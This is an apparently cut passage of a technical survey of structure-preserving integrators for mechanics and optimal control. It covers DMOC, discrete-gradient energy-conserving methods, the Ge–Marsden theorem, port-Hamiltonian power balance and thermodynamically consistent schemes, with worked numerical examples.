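Discrete variational mechanics grew out of work on optimal control in the 1960s, and Junge and colleagues later applied it to optimal control. Solving an optimal control problem means finding the forces that move a machine from one state to another while minimizing a quantity such as fuel use. In discrete mechanics and optimal control (DMOC), the unknowns are the positions and forces along the whole trajectory, and the forced discrete Euler–Lagrange equations are constraints. A standard solver adjusts the positions and forces together until the constraints hold and it can't reduce that quantity any further.

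Junge and colleagues first tested DMOC on a satellite with a weak engine that moves from a circular orbit of radius 5 to one of radius 6, in scaled units. The aim was to minimize the square of the thrust, added up over the flight. They solved the problem for one revolution with up to 50 grid points and for two with up to 100. They compared DMOC with optimizers whose constraints came from Euler's method and from the midpoint rule, both applied to positions and velocities. Over two revolutions, DMOC and the midpoint rule gave totals between about 0.0245 and 0.0285 on every grid with 10 or more points, while Euler's results started near 0.1 and approached the others only as the grid became finer. Junge and colleagues then applied the computed thrust in a much more accurate simulation, with a step of 0.001. In the plots of how far the satellite ended from its target, the scale reaches 8 for Euler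 and 0.4 for the other two.

Euler's error made this transfer appear to require more control effort than it did, so the optimizer did not exploit the error. An error in the opposite direction would have made the route look easier than it was. DMOC was little more accurate than the midpoint rule in this comparison. Its clearest benefit was that the optimization problem was half as large, because velocities are not separate unknowns. Junge and colleagues did not report computing times, so it remains unclear how much time this saves in practice.

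In *Discrete Mechanics and Optimal Control* (DMOC), a 2008 preprint of a 2011 journal article, Ober-Blöbaum, Junge and Marsden examined the momentum balance. They argue that minimizing control effort makes sense only if the simulated system responds exactly to the control forces. In their example, a satellite climbs from a radius of 30 km to one of 330 km, which the model allows because it treats the Earth as a point. They compared the change in angular momentum over each time interval with the impulse from the engine. With DMOC, the two agreed to numerical accuracy, as the forced Noether theorem requires.

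They also tried the midpoint rule in two forms. The form written in positions and momenta is equivalent to DMOC and passed the same test, but the form written in positions and velocities failed. In the momentum form, the satellite's angular momentum is itself a variable, and the rule changes it by exactly the impulse. In the velocity form, the program has to calculate angular momentum as mr²φ̇, where φ̇ is the rate of turning, and the rule does not change this product by exactly the impulse. The optimizer therefore worked with an incorrect momentum balance in the velocity form.

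Ober-Blöbaum and colleagues also prove that DMOC converges. Near a sufficiently regular optimum of the exact problem, the discrete problem has its own optimum once the step h is small enough, and this converges to the exact optimum as h goes to zero. The proof excludes problems with limits on the controls or a prescribed final state, such as the satellite transfer. It also does not rule out other discrete optima at a finite step that correspond to nothing in the exact problem. An optimizer that exploits integration error would be at such a point. Their solver finds only local optima, and in almost all of their examples different starting guesses could lead to different solutions.

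### A 2026 optimizer for rigid bodies

*LIEIPM* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to rigid bodies such as quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. Its optimizer works directly with rotation matrices, so every candidate trajectory consists of valid orientations. The optimizer's constraints come from a variational integrator for rotating bodies.

They claim more for the integrator than the theory supports. They write that the discretization conserves the Lagrangian, T − U, but this isn't constant even in exact motion. When a ball falls, T rises and U drops, so T − U grows. They also write that the integrator conserves energy, but variational theory gives only a bounded energy error, and only for motion without motors, so the bound doesn't cover a quadrotor's powered flight.

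The gap between claim and theorem already appears in free fall. The equations that Teng and colleagues use for vertical motion move the height by hv and then reduce v by gh, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The energy calculated from this height and velocity rises by ½g²h² per kilogram at every step, which at h = 0.01 seconds adds about 0.48 joules per kilogram in each second of fall. As with semi-implicit Euler, this happens because the velocity corresponds to a time half a step later than the position. The energy is exactly constant if we calculate it with the momentum that the discrete Lagrangian defines, v + ½gh per kilogram. A reward or safety check that used the stored velocity would still include the false gain.

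Their equations do satisfy the momentum theorem. Let the matrix Rₙ be the body's orientation, let Fₙ be its rotation during the step, so that Rₙ₊₁ = RₙFₙ, and let J be a constant matrix that describes how its mass is distributed. Define Aₙ = FₙJ − JFₙᵀ, which divided by h is the angular momentum as seen from the body. Without torque, the discrete equation of Teng and colleagues is

Aₙ₊₁ = JFₙ − FₙᵀJ = FₙᵀAₙFₙ

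It follows that Rₙ₊₁Aₙ₊₁Rₙ₊₁ᵀ = RₙAₙRₙᵀ, so without torque the angular momentum in the room's frame is exactly constant. When the propellers apply a torque, the angular momentum changes by exactly h times that torque per step. Both results hold for every trajectory that satisfies the constraints, however the optimizer found it. In practice, they hold to within the solver's tolerance.

Teng and colleagues compared their optimizer with general-purpose solvers on a quadrotor planning problem. Without added noise, their optimizer converged in 999 runs and took 16 milliseconds on average, while the widely used solver IPOPT converged in 862 and took 945 milliseconds. At the highest noise level, their optimizer converged in 901 runs, while ACADO, an optimal control package, converged in 996 but took about ten times as long. Every solver in the comparison used a variational integrator, so the differences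 come from the solvers and how they represent rotations, not from better conservation.

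## Exact energy conservation and the Ge–Marsden limit

Variational integrators conserve momentum exactly but keep energy only within a band. Discrete gradient methods conserve energy exactly, at any step size and for any smooth energy function. However, the 1988 Ge–Marsden theorem shows that an integrator with a fixed step size can't in general both conserve energy exactly and be symplectic.

### The discrete gradient

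The gradient of the energy, ∇H, is the vector of its derivatives with respect to every position and momentum. If y stands for the whole state, frictionless motion obeys

ẏ = J∇H(y)

where J is the matrix from the symplectic condition. J is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −J. For any vector v, the product v·Jv therefore equals its own negative and must be zero. The exact motion always runs at right angles to the gradient, along a surface of constant energy.

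A finite step leaves this surface because the gradient changes on the way. A discrete gradient G(y, Y) is a substitute for ∇H that depends on both the old state y and the new state Y. It must satisfy two conditions:

G(y, Y)·(Y − y) = H(Y) − H(y)  
G(y, y) = ∇H(y)

The integrator is then Y = y + hJG(y, Y), and one line proves that it conserves energy:

H(Y) − H(y) = G·(Y − y) = h G·JG = 0

The proof needs neither a small h nor a constant one, and it says nothing about accuracy.

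For a function of one variable, the difference quotient is the only discrete gradient. With more variables there are infinitely many, as Gebhardt, Romero and Rolfes (2019), in *A new conservative/dissipative time integration scheme for nonlinear mechanical systems*, explain, because energy conservation fixes only the component of G along Y − y. Oscar Gonzalez's formula of 1996 takes the gradient at the midpoint ȳ = ½(y + Y) and adds the smallest correction that makes the energy difference exact:

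G = ∇H(ȳ) + [H(Y) − H(y) − ∇H(ȳ)·(Y − y)] (Y − y)/|Y − y|²

The average vector field method, which Quispel and McLaren described in 2008, averages the gradient along the straight line between the two states:

G = ∫₀¹ ∇H(y + s(Y − y)) ds

This satisfies the first condition because adding up the slope along a line gives the difference in height between its ends.

### One step of a quartic spring

The implicit midpoint rule uses ∇H(ȳ) without any correction. For a unit mass with potential energy U(q), it and the discrete gradient method share the position update Q = q + ½h(p + P), where capitals denote the new values. They differ in the force. The midpoint rule uses −U′(q̄), with q̄ = ½(q + Q), and the discrete gradient method uses

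−[U(Q) − U(q)]/(Q − q)

On a linear spring, U = ½kq² and the quotient is ½k(q + Q) = kq̄. The two methods coincide, so the midpoint rule conserves the energy of a linear spring exactly. Now let the spring stiffen as it stretches, with U = ¼q⁴. The quotient becomes ½(q² + Q²)q̄, whereas the midpoint rule uses q̄³. Working out the difference shows that each midpoint step changes the energy by

⅛(Q² − q²)(Q − q)²

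The energy falls as the mass moves towards the centre and rises as it moves out again. In general, the midpoint rule conserves energy only if the potential is quadratic (Liu, 2022, *On the design of energy-decaying momentum-conserving integrator for nonlinear dynamics*).

Suppose the mass starts from rest at q = 1, where its energy is 0.25, and takes one coarse step of h = 0.5. The discrete gradient method has to solve

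Q = 1 − (h²/8)(1 + Q)(1 + Q²)

Starting from the guess Q = 1 and substituting repeatedly gives 0.875, 0.8965, 0.8931 and, after seven rounds, 0.893576.

| | Position | Momentum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact motion | 0.8823 | −0.4439 | 0.25000 |
| Implicit midpoint | 0.8939 | −0.4245 | 0.24972 |
| Discrete gradient | 0.8936 | −0.4257 | 0.25000 |

The midpoint rule loses 0.11 percent of the energy in this step and the discrete gradient method loses none, but their position errors are almost equal, at 0.0116 and 0.0113.

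### Angular momentum and elastic bodies

Robert LaBudde and Donald Greenspan developed energy-conserving rules for particles in the 1970s, and theirs conserved angular momentum as well. For a unit mass at distance r from a fixed centre, with potential energy V(r), Liu writes their method as

Q − q = h p̄  
P − p = −h · [V(R) − V(r)]/(R − r) · (q + Q)/(r + R)

where q and Q are now vectors, R is the new distance and p̄ is the mean momentum. The kinetic energy changes by (P − p)·p̄, which equals (P − p)·(Q − q)/h. Since (q + Q)·(Q − q) is R² − r², this comes to −[V(R) − V(r)], exactly what the potential energy gains. The angular momentum changes by

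q̄ × (P − p) + (Q − q) × p̄

and both products vanish because the change in momentum is parallel to q̄ and the change in position is parallel to p̄.

A discrete gradient does not automatically have this property. Gebhardt and colleagues give the extra condition that the discrete force must do no work when the midpoint configuration shifts or rotates as a whole. Gonzalez's formula violates this condition when applied directly to the positions of several bodies. Its correction pushes each body along that body's own displacement. If the bodies drift in the same direction, these pushes don't cancel, and the system speeds up or slows down without any outside force. The average vector field preserves linear momentum for bodies that act only on one another, but generally not angular momentum, because its average force need not point along q̄. Gonzalez's remedy was to write the energy in terms of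 quantities that a rotation leaves unchanged, such as distances, before discretizing it. For a central force, this recovers LaBudde and Greenspan's rule.

Engineers wanted exact energy conservation because some integrators that are stable at every step size for linear vibrations can lose that stability in nonlinear problems. *A review of structure-preserving numerical methods for engineering applications* (Sharma, Patil and Woolsey, 2020) attributes most of the work on energy-momentum methods to this discovery. One early approach added conservation of energy and momentum to the equations as constraints, but the solver then had trouble converging.

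In 1992, Juan Simo and Nils Tarnow found a simpler method for elastic solids whose stress is proportional to a strain measure that is quadratic in the positions. Their method is the midpoint rule, except that it uses the average of the stresses at the two ends of the step instead of the stress at the midpoint. Similarly, for the quartic spring, whose force is −q² times q, the conserving version averages q² over the two ends but takes the remaining q at the midpoint. This leaves no division in the formula. Gonzalez's formula later extended the method to elastic materials in general.

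Sharma and colleagues describe two other constructions. Both start from a family of rules that conserve momentum for any parameter values. The projection method multiplies the midpoint velocity and force by factors chosen to conserve energy. The collocation method keeps these factors at one and conserves energy by moving the point at which the force is evaluated.

### What exact conservation costs

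Störmer–Verlet needs one new force calculation per step, while the small quartic example needed seven rounds of substitution to reach six decimal places. A faster solver would need fewer rounds, but in a large structure each round involves a coupled system of equations for all the moving parts. Stopping early leaves an energy error, so the solver's tolerance limits how well energy is conserved.

The quotient [V(R) − V(r)]/(R − r) causes a different problem when R is very close to r, because both differences are tiny and rounding error dominates the result. With energies of about 1 and double-precision arithmetic, a distance change of 10⁻¹⁰ leaves an error of roughly 10⁻⁶ in the force. R comes very close to r at the turning points of an orbit, and constantly when a system settles to rest. The problem can start much earlier. Liu cites elasticity calculations in which significant errors appeared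 once the denominator fell to about 10⁻², because of how the program decomposed the deformation.

The usual remedy is to replace the quotient by V′ at the mean distance whenever |R − r| is below a set tolerance. The energy then changes by about V‴(R − r)³/24 per step. For V‴ = 1 and a distance change of 0.01, the change is 4 × 10⁻⁸, but a million such errors of the same sign would add up to 0.04.

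Liu instead gives up exact conservation and guarantees that the energy never rises. His simplest method splits V into a part whose graph curves upward, V₁, and a part whose graph curves downward, V₂, and replaces the quotient by V₁′(R) + V₂′(r). A convex curve lies above its tangents and a concave one below, so

V(R) − V(r) ≤ [V₁′(R) + V₂′(r)](R − r)

The right-hand side is the kinetic energy the particle loses, so the potential energy increases by at most that amount. The method conserves angular momentum but is only first-order accurate. Liu also constructs two second-order versions. As with implicit Euler on the linear spring, the computed motion can still lose energy even when there is no friction.

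An exactly conserving method retains the energy of vibrations that are too fast for the step size to resolve. Gebhardt and colleagues therefore note that conserving methods may not be the most robust choice for stiff systems. Engineers often deliberately remove energy by adding numerical damping that acts mainly on the high frequencies.

### The Ge–Marsden theorem

Conserving energy exactly also generally means giving up symplecticity. A geometric argument shows why for systems with one position and one momentum. Exact motion carries area at the constant rate ε along the strip between the energy curve E and a neighbouring curve E + ε. An integrator that conserves energy also moves points along this strip. If it preserves area too, two points separated by a given time along the exact motion must stay separated by that time. Every point on the curve therefore moves forward by the same amount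 of time, so the integrator computes the exact motion, although the time it advances may differ from the intended step.

On a linear spring, the implicit midpoint rule preserves both area and energy, but each step turns the state through an angle of 2 arctan(hw/2) instead of hw, so at hw = 0.1 the computed spring runs about 0.08 percent slow.

On the quartic spring, each step of the discrete gradient method with h = 0.5 advances the mass along the exact motion by a time that depends on where the step starts. A step from the turning point takes the mass to where the exact motion would be after a time of 0.474, while a step from the centre with the same energy advances it by 0.499. The method therefore can't preserve area. In the first step from the turning point, a small patch of states grows by 1.1 percent, and it shrinks again as the mass moves outwards.

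Ge Zhong and Jerrold Marsden proved the general result in *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988). If a system's only conserved quantities are H and functions of H, then a fixed-step integrator that is symplectic and conserves H exactly reproduces the system's exact trajectories up to a change in the timing.

The proof treats the step size h as time. As h grows from zero, the computed next state traces a curve from the starting state. Every step map is symplectic, so at each h this curve follows the motion of some Hamiltonian K. The integrator conserves H, so H stays constant along the curve, which means ∇H·J∇K = 0. Exchanging H and K changes only the sign of this expression, so the exact motion of the original system also keeps K constant. That system conserves only functions of H, so K must be a function of H, and its motion follows the same paths as the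 original system at a different speed.

The assumption about other conserved quantities is essential. Suppose the midpoint rule with h = 0.1 is applied to two unconnected linear springs with w = 1 and w = 10. The method is symplectic and conserves the energy of each spring, but the first spring oscillates 0.08 percent too slowly and the second 7.3 percent too slowly. No single change of time variable can turn their combined path into the exact one. The theorem doesn't apply because this system conserves two separate energies.

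Ge and Marsden's conclusion seems to rule out a practical method, since computing exact trajectories is usually impossible. In *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators*, Tupper pointed out that this inference was plausible but unproven. He defined a "computationally reasonable" integrator as one in which each step depends on H only through its value and derivatives at finitely many points. This covers explicit and implicit Runge–Kutta methods and methods that project each step back onto the energy surface. It excludes methods that require the exact integral of a general function, such as the average vector field method in its exact form, but a program has to replace that integral with a finite sum.

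Tupper's proof starts with a free particle moving at speed 1. Suppose that a reasonable integrator conserves energy and area for every system with one position and one momentum. By the strip argument, it moves the free particle forward by the same distance from every starting point. A step from q = 0 and a step from some distant q₀ each evaluate the system at only finitely many points. Tupper adds a hill, which can be as low as we like, to the potential energy just beyond q₀, shaped so that it is zero at all of these points. The integrator therefore produces the same two steps as before. By the strip argument, both steps must still cover the same amount of time along the exact motion, and the step from q = 0, where the potential energy is still zero, determines that time. But the hill slows a particle that starts at q₀, so its exact motion in that time falls short of the computed step. This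 contradiction proves that no reasonable integrator can conserve both energy and area for all such systems.

With more than one position, preserving volume in position-momentum space is a weaker requirement than symplecticity, and Tupper could not rule out an integrator that preserves energy and volume for every system with, for example, exactly two positions. He conjectures that none exists, and proves this for integrators that leave a variable unchanged when H does not depend on it. Some special systems do allow an integrator to preserve both energy and volume. Researchers have also approximated general Hamiltonians by piecewise functions for which a program can preserve both. This keeps the approximate energy exactly constant, but not the original energy.

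For general-purpose simulation with a fixed step, Sharma and colleagues therefore divide the methods into two families: energy-momentum integrators and symplectic-momentum integrators.

### Solving for the step size

Kane, Marsden and Ortiz (1999), in *Symplectic-energy-momentum preserving variational integrators*, tried to preserve symplectic structure, energy and momentum together. They treated time as another coordinate and solved for the step size together with the next position, using an extra equation that requires energy to be conserved. Yosi Shibberu had independently proved in 1994 that a related method was symplectic and conserved energy.

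A suitable step size may not exist, however. Shibberu (2018), in *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?*, answers the question in his title with a loose "no". His equations require the energy to have its prescribed value at the midpoint of each step. If the energy at the current state exceeds that value by δ, then to leading order the step must satisfy

h² = 8δ/ψ

where ψ measures how the energy surface curves in the direction of motion. When δ and ψ have opposite signs, h² would have to be negative. For a pendulum of unit mass and length in unit gravity, at angle q from hanging straight down,

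ψ = p² cos q + sin² q

ψ is positive whenever the pendulum swings below the horizontal, but becomes negative if it passes above the horizontal fast enough. Near where ψ changes sign, the solutions branch into what Shibberu calls ghost trajectories. He also identifies states from which the equations have no solution even for arbitrarily small steps. According to Sharma and colleagues, the equations are ill-conditioned even where a solution exists, so small numerical errors can greatly affect the result.

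Researchers also disagree about why these methods don't contradict the Ge–Marsden theorem. Shibberu rejects Kane, Marsden and Ortiz's explanation. He argues that a variable-step symplectic method becomes a fixed-step method once time is treated as a coordinate, so the theorem still applies. His own equations conserve the value of H at the midpoints, but H calculated at the stored states would still vary slightly.

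### The right energy on the wrong path

The state of n particles in space has 6n components, and fixing the total energy removes only one way for that state to be wrong. For the quartic spring, only the timing can still be wrong, so the computed mass follows the correct curve but lags behind. With more moving parts, the computed state can also leave the exact path while its energy stays constant.

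The energy can end up in the wrong part of the machine as well. Take two quartic springs with no physical connection, one at position a and the other at position b, and apply Gonzalez's formula to their combined potential energy. The correction term uses the total energy difference and the total displacement, so it couples the springs. In one step, the first spring's energy changes by

¼ (Δa)²(Δb)² (āΔa − b̄Δb) / [(Δa)² + (Δb)²]

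where Δ marks the change in a position and the bar its mean, and the second spring's energy changes by the opposite amount. Suppose that each starts with an energy of 0.25, the first at rest at a = 1 and the second moving outwards through b = 0. With h = 0.5, the first spring then loses about 0.17 percent of its energy in one step, and the second gains exactly as much.

The average vector field method does not transfer energy between the unconnected springs, because its force on each spring depends only on that spring's own position. Both methods would pass a check of total energy, but with Gonzalez's formula, a controller that draws power from the second spring could collect energy that no simulated force delivered to that spring.

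## Motors, damping and heat: keeping the power balance

A simulation of a machine without motors or friction should conserve energy exactly, but a simulation of a robot should account correctly for the power that motors add and friction removes. A simulation also should not conserve energy when the energy function itself changes with time. For example, gradually stiffening a stretched spring takes work, which raises its stored energy. In *Variational integrators for time-dependent Lagrangian systems on Lie groups*, Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues (2026) argue that a method for such systems should respect the energy balance rather than impose artificial conservation.

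### Port-Hamiltonian systems

Port-Hamiltonian systems are models in which the energy supplied, stored and lost appear as separate terms. Let x be the whole state of a machine and H its stored energy. The standard form is

ẋ = (J − R)∇H + Gu  
y = Gᵀ∇H

The matrix J is skew-symmetric, as before, and describes how energy moves around inside the machine. The matrix R describes friction. It is symmetric, and v·Rv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The inputs u are forces or torques from outside, and the matrix G determines where they act. The outputs y are the matching velocities, so the product yᵀu is the power entering the machine. Each input and its matching output form a port.

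For a unit mass on a spring of stiffness k, with viscous friction −cp and a motor force u, the state is (q, p) and ∇H is (kq, p). The only non-zero entry of R is c, in the momentum row, and y is the velocity p. The equations become q̇ = p and ṗ = −kq − cp + u.

The power balance takes one line:

Ḣ = ∇H·ẋ = ∇H·J∇H − ∇H·R∇H + ∇H·Gu = −∇H·R∇H + yᵀu ≤ yᵀu

The J term vanishes because J is skew-symmetric. For the spring, this gives Ḣ = −cp² + pu, so the stored energy never rises by more than the motor supplies. If H cannot fall below zero, the system is passive, whatever the controller does.

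Two such systems keep this property when they are connected. Celledoni and Høiseth (2017), in *Energy-Preserving and Passivity-Consistent Numerical Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, set u = −y₂ and u₂ = y, where the subscript marks the second system. The total power through the two ports is then yᵀu + y₂ᵀu₂ = 0, so any energy that leaves one system through its port enters the other. Adding the two balances shows that the combined energy cannot increase unless there are further ports to the outside. An engineer can therefore model a robot from links, gearboxes and motors and check each part separately.

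However, the two exchanges must happen in the same time step. Suppose a program saves computation by giving the first system the second one's output from the previous step. If each system has one input and one output, the powers then add up to yₙ(y₂,ₙ − y₂,ₙ₋₁). This is generally not zero, so the connection creates or destroys energy even though each system's own power balance is exact.

### The balance over one step

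Most classical time-stepping methods lose the power balance, as Mehrmann and Unger (2022) note in *Control of port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic systems and applications*. Celledoni and Høiseth restore it with a discrete gradient, the substitute for ∇H that reproduces exact energy differences. Call it D, and let X be the new state. Their method is

X = x + h[(J − R)D + Gu]  
η = GᵀD

where η is a discrete output that replaces y. The first property of D gives

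H(X) − H(x) = D·(X − x) = −h D·RD + h ηᵀu

This holds for every step size and every input u. J, R and G may depend on the state, and the program may evaluate them at the midpoint of the step, as long as J stays skew-symmetric and D·RD is never negative.

On the damped spring, with bars for the means of old and new values, the step is

Q = q + h p̄  
P = p + h(−k q̄ − c p̄ + u)

and the energy changes by h u p̄ − h c p̄². Since h p̄ = Q − q, the motor's contribution is u(Q − q), the exact work of a constant force.

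With k = 100, c = 1 and h = 0.01, suppose the motor pushes with 10 newtons on a 1 kg mass that starts at rest at q = 0. Solving the two equations gives p̄ = 0.04963, so the mass ends the step at 0.09926 metres per second. The motor does 4.963 millijoules of work, friction removes 0.025, and the stored energy rises by 4.938. If the program calculated the work from the old velocity, it would record zero, while the new velocity would give 9.926 millijoules, twice the correct value.

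The error matters most when the controller can change the force at every step. Suppose the same mass has no spring or friction, and the motor pushes it forwards with 10 newtons for one step and backwards with 10 newtons for the next. The mass is at rest again after two steps, so the motor has done no net work.

| Velocity used to measure work | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
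| Old velocity | 0 | −10 mJ | −10 mJ |
| New velocity | +10 mJ | 0 | +10 mJ |
| Mean velocity, p̄ | +5 mJ | −5 mJ | 0 |

A reward function that used the old velocity would show the motor recovering half a joule per second just by shaking the mass. If the simulated robot had a battery that stored recovered energy, an optimizer could charge it this way. The integrator would compute the motion correctly, and the false energy would come entirely from how the program measured the work.

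Friction needs the same care, because calculating it from the old velocity can add energy. An otherwise free mass then obeys P = (1 − hc)p. At hc = 3, P is −2p, so friction quadruples the kinetic energy. If the program uses the mean of the old and new velocities instead, P is −0.2p and the mass keeps 4 percent of its energy. This update is passive but inaccurate, since real viscous friction would leave the mass moving forwards at 5 percent of its original speed.

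A digital controller that reads the velocity once per step and applies the force −Kp until the next reading produces exactly the same motion. At hK = 3 it also quadruples the energy, but here the gain is physically correct, because a real motor that reacted so late would shake the machine too. When the discrete output is used, the whole gain, 1.5p² for a unit mass, is counted as energy supplied by the motor. Celledoni and Høiseth prove that a braking force computed from η always removes energy, but the program must solve for that force and the next state together, and a real digital controller does not have η in advance.

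### How the available schemes compare

Collocation is another way to discretize the balance. It approximates the motion within a step by a polynomial that satisfies the equations of motion at a few chosen points. Kotyczka and Lefèvre (2018), in *Discrete-time port-Hamiltonian systems*, compare the rise in stored energy over each step with the energy supplied through the ports. For a quadratic energy such as the linear spring's, they prove that the two are exactly equal if the points are the Gauss–Legendre points, and that no other collocation method achieves this. With one point, the Gauss–Legendre method is the implicit midpoint rule.

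Kotyczka and Lefèvre tested the theory on a linear oscillator that received a smooth push between times 8 and 10, using step sizes h from 0.005 to 0.5. With one, two and three Gauss–Legendre points, the supplied and stored energies agreed, but both differed from the exact solution by amounts that shrank with the second, fourth and sixth power of h, respectively. An exact balance therefore doesn't guarantee accurate energies. They also tried Lobatto pairs, a family whose two-stage member is Störmer–Verlet. The three-stage pair has a small mismatch between supplied and stored energy, of the same order as the method's general error. This mismatch was hard to see in the test with the push but clear when they added friction.

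Robots rarely behave like linear springs, and Celledoni and Høiseth prove that no Runge–Kutta method keeps the power balance for every energy function. Their counterexample has the energy H = p − F(q), which makes q advance at speed 1. Over each step, p must then rise by the integral of F's slope, plus the contribution of a constant push. A Runge–Kutta method samples that slope at finitely many points, so it gets the integral wrong for some F. A discrete gradient avoids this error because it uses energy values directly.

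In one of their experiments, a controller acted on a spinning rigid body with the large step of 0.5, and the change in energy matched the external work to rounding error. In another, a pendulum started near the top with enough speed to go over, while a weak controller slowed it down. Both the implicit midpoint rule and the improved Euler method, a standard second-order rule, predicted the wrong number of full turns before the pendulum settled. The discrete gradient method and the ordinary average vector field method were both hard to distinguish from the exact solution, so this test does not show a separate benefit from the discrete output. In a third test, on a capacitor microphone with electrical and mechanical losses, the midpoint rule did about as well as the new method.

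Celledoni and Høiseth show that splitting can also guarantee passivity if the program alternates between exact frictionless motion and exact motion under the controller's braking. Every substep must run forwards in time, because braking that runs backwards adds energy. This limits such methods to second order, because higher-order splitting methods with real coefficients need some backward substeps.

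Joints in a machine add equations that contain no rates of change, such as the condition that a rod keeps its length. *Structure-preserving discretization for port-Hamiltonian descriptor systems* (Mehrmann and Morandin, 2019) extends the port-Hamiltonian form and the Gauss–Legendre result to systems with such equations. The force in a rod enters through J, so it can transfer energy between bodies but cannot create it. The test case was an electrical circuit with a generator, a transmission line and a load. After the generator was switched off, the currents and voltages oscillated while the stored energy fell steadily, as it should.

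The exact balance in their work still requires a quadratic energy. Extending discrete gradients to constrained systems is harder because the gradient may appear in the equations only as the product of a matrix and another vector. *Structure-Preserving Time Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems via Discrete Gradient Pairs* (2023) addresses this by discretizing the matrix and the vector together.

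Kinon, Morandin and Schulze (2025), in *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations*, then tested a more direct method, which uses discrete gradients, on a small mechanism. It had four masses joined by two rigid bars, two nonlinear springs and a damper whose strength depended on its length. With a time step of 0.01, the energy lost in each step matched the damper's work to within the solver's accuracy, but under a midpoint scheme the two differed. With larger steps, the midpoint scheme sometimes increased the total energy, although the mechanism had no motor. The discrete gradient method gave physically sensible results up to a step of 0.25. At 0.4, neither method's equation solver converged. Because the experiment had no inputs, it tested the damping term of the power balance but not the motor term.

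### Following the energy into heat

In port-Hamiltonian models with friction, the lost energy simply leaves the model. If we also include the heat, total energy is constant again, and the second law of thermodynamics adds the requirement that entropy must not fall. GENERIC, which stands for "general equation for the nonequilibrium reversible-irreversible coupling", covers both laws. Mathematicians call the same structure metriplectic. For an isolated system with state z, energy E and entropy S, it has the form

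ż = L∇E + M∇S

L is skew-symmetric and generates the frictionless motion. M, the friction matrix, is symmetric, and v·Mv is never negative. Two degeneracy conditions connect the parts:

L∇S = 0  
M∇E = 0

The first prevents frictionless motion from changing the entropy, and the second prevents friction from changing the total energy. Both laws follow directly:

Ė = ∇E·L∇E + ∇E·M∇S = 0 + (M∇E)·∇S = 0  
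Ṡ = ∇S·L∇E + ∇S·M∇S = −(L∇S)·∇E + ∇S·M∇S ≥ 0

To apply this to the damped spring, add a heat reservoir with energy e and temperature T. The state is (q, p, e), and the total energy is ½p² + ½kq² + e. The entropy depends only on e, with slope 1/T. L is the usual matrix for q and p, with zeros for e. The friction matrix is

M = cT vvᵀ, with v = (0, 1, −p)

The gradient ∇E = (kq, p, 1) gives v·∇E = p − p = 0, so the second condition holds. The product M∇S is (0, −cp, cp²). The mass loses momentum at the rate cp, the reservoir gains energy at the rate cp², and the entropy grows at the rate cp²/T.

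An integrator satisfies both laws if the conditions also hold for its discrete quantities. For the spring, this means using p̄ instead of p in v, so that the reservoir receives h c p̄² per step. In the earlier example, this equals the 0.025 millijoules that friction removed. The total energy of spring and reservoir then rises by exactly the motor's work. If the program calculated the heat from the new velocity, the reservoir would receive four times the energy that the mass lost to friction. An optimizer could exploit that surplus only if the simulated machine could use heat, for example to drive an engine.

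In 2009, Ignacio Romero, one of Gebhardt's coauthors, published integrators of this kind for bodies that deform and heat up, and called them thermodynamically consistent. Hans Christian Öttinger set a stricter goal in *GENERIC* (2018), a review of the theory, by requiring an integrator to preserve the whole structure, as a symplectic method does for frictionless motion. This structure includes the two degeneracy conditions, the properties of M, and the Jacobi identity, a condition on how L varies with the state. He constructed such integrators for systems with a single dissipative process.

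*Structure-preserving integrators for dissipative systems based on reversible-irreversible splitting* (Shang and Öttinger, 2018) made the approach more practical by combining it with backward error analysis. It computes the frictionless part with a symplectic method, which conserves a modified energy instead of E, and then changes the friction matrix to match the modified energy. For semi-implicit Euler on the spring, the modified energy is ½p² + ½kq² − ½hkpq, whose slope in the direction of p is p − ½hkq. With the original v, friction would change the modified energy at every step, and the method would lose its long-term guarantee. Replacing p in v by p − ½hkq prevents this. For general systems, a program must truncate the series for the modified energy, so the match is only approximate. In the paper's experiments, these integrators controlled errors in both energy and entropy better than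 the alternatives.

### Contact geometry and damping

Contact-geometry integrators treat damping as part of the mechanics instead of as an outside force. They add one variable to the state, the accumulated action A. Gustav Herglotz's variational principle defines it by an equation in which the Lagrangian may depend on A itself. For a mechanical energy H₀ and a constant friction rate γ, the equations are

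q̇ = ∂H₀/∂p  
ṗ = −∂H₀/∂q − γp  
Ȧ = p·q̇ − H₀ − γA

These imply that H₀ + γA decays exactly as exp(−γt). A programmer can check a simulation against this law, but H₀ + γA is not the machine's energy in joules. Adding a constant to the potential energy changes the value of H₀ + γA and the history of A, but not the motion.

If the kinetic energy depends only on momentum, a program can alternate exact substeps. The damping substep multiplies the momentum by exp(−γh), so it can never add kinetic energy. Robot arms are harder to simulate because their inertia depends on their joint angles. *A Projected Semiexplicit Integrator for Dissipative Systems with Configuration-Dependent Kinetic Energy* (Loera-Galeana, Mejía and colleagues, 2026) handles this by using two copies of the positions and momenta. Each copy's update uses values from the other, which makes the updates explicit, and a small solve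 then brings the copies back together. The method applies half a step of damping before and after these operations.

On a damped double pendulum, a damped spherical pendulum and a particle on a torus, the method was second-order accurate. It kept long-term energy errors under control at large time steps where two related methods with duplicated variables failed to follow the solution. But Loera-Galeana and colleagues found that on the spherical pendulum and the torus, simpler splittings preserve the contact structure exactly and perform better for the same amount of computation. Their method is mainly useful for systems like the double pendulum. Their estimate of the structural error covers only a single step with constant friction.

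The friction model is also restrictive because it makes the friction on each joint proportional to that joint's momentum. In a double pendulum, this momentum depends on the speeds of both joints, so moving one joint produces a friction torque at the other, which ordinary bearings do not do. The decay law has no term for a motor, whereas the port-Hamiltonian balance covers motors and any friction matrix that only removes energy.

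### A correct balance with the wrong friction

With any of these methods, the discrete power balance holds for every admissible R, including R = 0 (no friction), so it cannot show whether the friction law is correct. For example, a real joint might have dry friction, with a constant torque of 0.5 newton-metres against the motion, while the simulator uses a viscous torque of 0.1 newton-metres for each radian per second. At 1 radian per second, the real joint loses 0.5 watts and the simulated one 0.1. At a tenth of that speed, the losses are 0.05 and 0.001 watts, so the simulated loss is fifty times too small. Turning the real joint through one radian takes at least half a joule at any speed, but in the simulator the energy needed approaches zero as the motion slows. An optimizer that minimizes energy would therefore move the joint very slowly, and neither a smaller time step nor a more exact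 power balance would correct this.

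## Rotating bodies

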